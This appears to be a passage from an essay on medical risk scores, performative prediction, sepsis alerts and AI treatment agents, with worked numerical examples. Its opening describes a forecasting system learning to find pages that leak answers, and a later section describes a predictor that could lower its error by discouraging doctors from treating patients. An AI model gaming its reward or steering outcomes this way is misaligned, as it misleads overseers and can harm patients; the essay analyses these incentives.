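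Training on past questions removes that incentive, because the system cannot change an event that has already happened. But it creates another, because the easiest way to score well on a past question is to find a page that reveals the answer. A system that learns to search from these rewards may therefore learn to look for such pages. Its training scores would keep improving, but this skill would not help it predict events that have not happened yet.

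## Risk scores that change what doctors do

A medical risk score, unlike a hurricane forecast, can change the outcome it predicts, because doctors act on it. In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks. On one set of patients, they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another program, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

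The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment more than made up for the danger of the asthma. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably also notice trouble breathing sooner and get to hospital earlier. If a hospital had used the score to send these patients home, they would have lost the care that made their scores low.

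The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what similar mistakes the networks might contain. They chose logistic regression because they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on 9,847 patients from the project, and it also rated asthma as protective. It rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective too, possibly for the same reason. A larger test set wouldn't have exposed the problem, because hospitals had given the test patients the same care.

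### Risk and benefit

A model trained on hospital records estimates risk under current practice, which is the chance of a bad outcome given the care that similar patients usually get. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know the treatment effect, which is the difference between a patient's risk with the treatment and without it.

Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if hospitals admit them and 25% die if they stay home, while for other patients the figures are 10% and 12%. The model returns 5% and 10%, so the patients with asthma look safer. But admission saves 20 in every 100 of them and only 2 in every 100 of the others. If hospitals have always admitted patients with asthma, the 25% isn't in the records, and more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. This limit of passive observation supports Gwern Branwen's case for acting.

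A patient's risk is sometimes a good guide to how much treatment will help. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in every group, it lowers a 40% risk by 10 percentage points and a 4% risk by only 1, so doctors can sensibly start with the patients at highest risk. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), cholesterol-lowering drugs probably work roughly this way. But this is a fact about the drugs that nobody could learn from the accuracy of the risk score.

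### A harmful forecast that comes true

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of radiotherapy's side effects. It decides to reserve the treatment for those with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients.

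A hypothetical example shows why the usual accuracy check would miss this. A hospital treats two groups of 100 patients. In group A, 60 die with treatment and 80 would die without it. In group B, 20 die with treatment. The hospital then introduces a score that correctly rates group A as higher risk, and stops treating group A.

| | Everyone treated | Group A untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in group A | 60 | 80 |
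| Deaths in group B | 20 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 100 |
| AUROC of the score | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Before the change, 80 patients died and 120 survived, which makes 9,600 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The score ranks 4,800 of these correctly, each with a death in group A and a survivor in group B. Another 4,000 pairs are ties within a group, which count as half, so the AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000)/9,600, or 0.71. After the change, 6,400 of 10,000 pairs are in the right order and 3,200 are tied, so the AUROC rises to 0.80 even though 20 more patients died.

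A score can also reduce deaths while its AUROC falls. If the hospital had at first treated only group B, and had begun treating group A as well because of the score, deaths would fall from 100 to 80 and the AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might then withdraw a score that was saving lives.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, gives a better warning. The score predicted that 60% of group A would die, and 80% did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a useful score must also lose its calibration, at least in the simple case where doctors previously treated everyone or no one. If the score stays calibrated, either treatment hasn't changed or it has changed only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on it. So poor calibration may be a sign of success, and even a rise in deaths could have a cause other than the score,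 such as sicker patients.

A false forecast can also be hard to correct once doctors act on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose doctors don't offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, and a model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records won't show the change, because none of these patients receive it.

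*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This could help, but there may be few such patients, and their doctors may have had some reason for hope that isn't in the records.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank may charge a high interest rate to an applicant it expects to default, which makes a default more likely. They judge a model by its performative risk:

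PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* is drawn from *D*(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ measures its error on a case *Z*, and E is the average. *D*(θ) is the population of cases that results when people act on the model. In ordinary machine learning, the model's predictions don't change this population.

Companies often deal with changing data by retraining their models. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers default at the standard interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a point to the actual risk. A model trained on the old records predicts 10%, so the bank raises its rates and 15% default. The retrained model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, both figures rise toward 20%, where retraining no longer changes the prediction.

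Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining leads to a stable model if, among other conditions, predictions don't affect outcomes too strongly. The bank's model is now perfectly calibrated, but twice as many customers default. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even settle on the model with the worst possible performative risk.

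Rewarding accuracy after deployment would make things worse for the patients in group A. If the score always gives their true risk, its average Brier score for them is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 when they get treatment and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 when they don't. Lower is better, so a system trained to improve this figure could do so by discouraging doctors from treating them. Genewein and colleagues worried about this incentive, and the stricter training rule that Bengio's group proposed in 2026 is meant to exclude it. But even a predictor without goals can do harm if people treat its estimate as advice. The pneumonia models learned only from old records and had no incentive to influence treatment, but they could still have led doctors to send the wrong people home.

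### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals have tried many risk scores for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives, so an alert could help even if it only makes a doctor look at a patient sooner.

Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of many American hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients. In 1,000 stays, it would flag 180 patients, including only about 23 of the 70 with sepsis.

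The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the model was partly predicting what the doctor already thought.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is much more accurate. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began in the next 12 hours.

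Even these figures may slightly overstate how well the model performs. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other criteria, doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture to look for infection. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the hospitals switched models. They didn't measure whether the new alerts saved lives, although 731 hospitals were using the model by August 2025.

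*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) describes a 2022 study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) across more than 590,000 patient visits. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. After adjustment for recorded differences between the patients, the relative reduction was 18.7%.

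This comparison has the same weakness as the asthma rule. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) rates the study at serious risk of bias and points out that staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are more clearly infected. Suppose the alerts have no effect, and equal numbers of patients are treated on well-staffed shifts, where 10% die, and understaffed ones, where 16% die. If staff respond quickly to 80% of alerts on well-staffed shifts and 40% on understaffed ones, then 12% of patients who get a quick response die, compared with 14.5% of the rest. The death rate is 17% lower with a quick response only because more of those patients were on well-staffed shifts.

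### Trials of alerts

A hospital can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the alerts. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024), researchers in Saudi Arabia ran a sepsis alert silently on 45 wards, then made it visible to staff in a few wards at a time, in random order. The trial had 60,055 patients, and HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts. Those patients were also more likely to have their blood lactate tested and get intravenous fluids.

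This is better evidence than the TREWS study, although the alert came from a simple checklist of breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The checklist would probably have a lower AUROC than Epic's new model, but researchers have measured what happens when doctors see its alerts.

More sophisticated alerts have had mixed results. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports that in a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without one. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) reports that in a randomised trial, an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, made no difference to the rate of early treatment, which was 39.0% in one group and 38.9% in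 the other.

Language models can also help by reviewing doctors' care afterwards. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers in San Diego randomly assigned 66 emergency doctors to receive either a language model's feedback on their sepsis care or the usual feedback. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance with the standard for sepsis care was 82.9% with the AI feedback and 70.1% with the usual feedback. Deaths within 30 days didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the trial had only 301 patients, too few to detect any but a very large effect.

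*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial of a predictor that reads heart tracings and warns doctors about high-risk patients. Among those patients, 0.2% died of heart problems when doctors received the warning and 2.4% when they didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 44% to 99%, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the roughly 90% observed. Doctors needed only a risk score to achieve this reduction, and they chose the treatment themselves.

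### Systems that recommend treatment

Some researchers have tried to have an AI choose the treatment. The best-known system, the AI Clinician, was introduced by Komorowski and colleagues in 2018. It used reinforcement learning on intensive-care patients' records to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Because it adjusts each recommendation to the patient's condition, it comes closer to an agent than a sepsis alert does. But it learned from what doctors had done and never tried a dose itself, so it lacks the main advantage Branwen claims for agents.

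Its training data can be misleading in much the same way as the pneumonia data. Doctors give more vasopressors to patients who are closer to death, so high doses tend to go with deaths even if the drugs help. If the records leave out some of what the doctor saw at the bedside, the system may estimate that the drugs are harmful.

Such systems are also hard to test on past records. Researchers want to know what would have happened if doctors had followed the system's advice, but the records show only what happened under the treatments doctors chose. A common method gives extra weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the advice. Suppose the system makes ten recommendations per patient and doctors match each one half the time. Only one patient in 1,024 would receive the recommended treatment throughout, or about ten in a database of 10,000. If two more of those ten had died, the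 estimated death rate would rise by 20 percentage points.

Yu and Huang (2023) call this a "severe evaluation challenge" in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*. Yet a 2022 paper titled *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* bases that claim entirely on past records.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used a simulated trial to find another problem. Researchers usually divide each patient's record into equal blocks of time, though doctors make decisions at irregular intervals. Systems trained on records divided this way adapted poorly when the timing became unpredictable. Tests on past records divided the same way couldn't detect this, so a system could look ready for a clinical trial when it wasn't.

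### Who has to experiment

People who favour agents can argue that all this supports them, because treatment effects are learned by acting and observing the result, and a system that only reads records may never learn them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that deploying a predictive model is itself an intervention, and Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be recast as reinforcement learning. On this view, a hospital that acts on a risk score and then retrains the model is already learning by trial and error, and would do better to let a system plan the trials.

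Alternatively, people can run the experiments and give the results to a predictor. Suppose doctors don't know whether treatment helps group A. A trial with about 80 treated patients and 80 untreated ones would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 80% mortality. A predictor trained on the results could then estimate each new patient's risk with and without treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models and say the best way to test one is to randomise which caregivers have access to it.

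An agent might run the trial more efficiently by moving new patients to the better option as results came in. On average, 16 more of the 80 untreated patients would die than if they had been treated, and an agent could save some of them this way. But statisticians can write a rule for assigning patients as results come in before the trial starts, just as they do for stopping a trial early.

Hospitals can learn from the cut-offs they already use. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* also describes a study of a score that triggered a meeting between a nurse and a doctor whenever a patient's risk passed a cut-off. Patients just above and just below the cut-off are almost alike, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the meeting. Near the cut-off, the meetings reduced the share of patients who needed more intensive care by about 10 percentage points. Hospitals could get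 stronger evidence by choosing at random which patients near the cut-off get a meeting, which would take only a few lines of code.

Code can also act on a score without waiting for a person. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system that calls a hospital's emergency team when a risk score indicates that a patient is getting worse. Fewer patients died after it was introduced, though the study wasn't randomised. The system needs a predictor and a threshold, and people still decide what to do at the bedside.

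The argument for agents is stronger when treatment involves a long series of decisions. If doctors can choose from 25 combinations of doses every four hours, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences over 40 hours. No trial could compare them all, but a system that learned from its own results might find a good one that nobody would have thought to test. AlphaGo could learn by playing against itself, but no simulator reproduces sepsis well enough for a system to learn that way, so it would have to learn by treating patients.

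Caruana and colleagues note that it usually isn't ethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. Doctors can justify a trial when they don't know which treatment is better and the patients agree to take part. An agent that tried out doses to see what happened would also be experimenting on people and would need the same justification for each dose.
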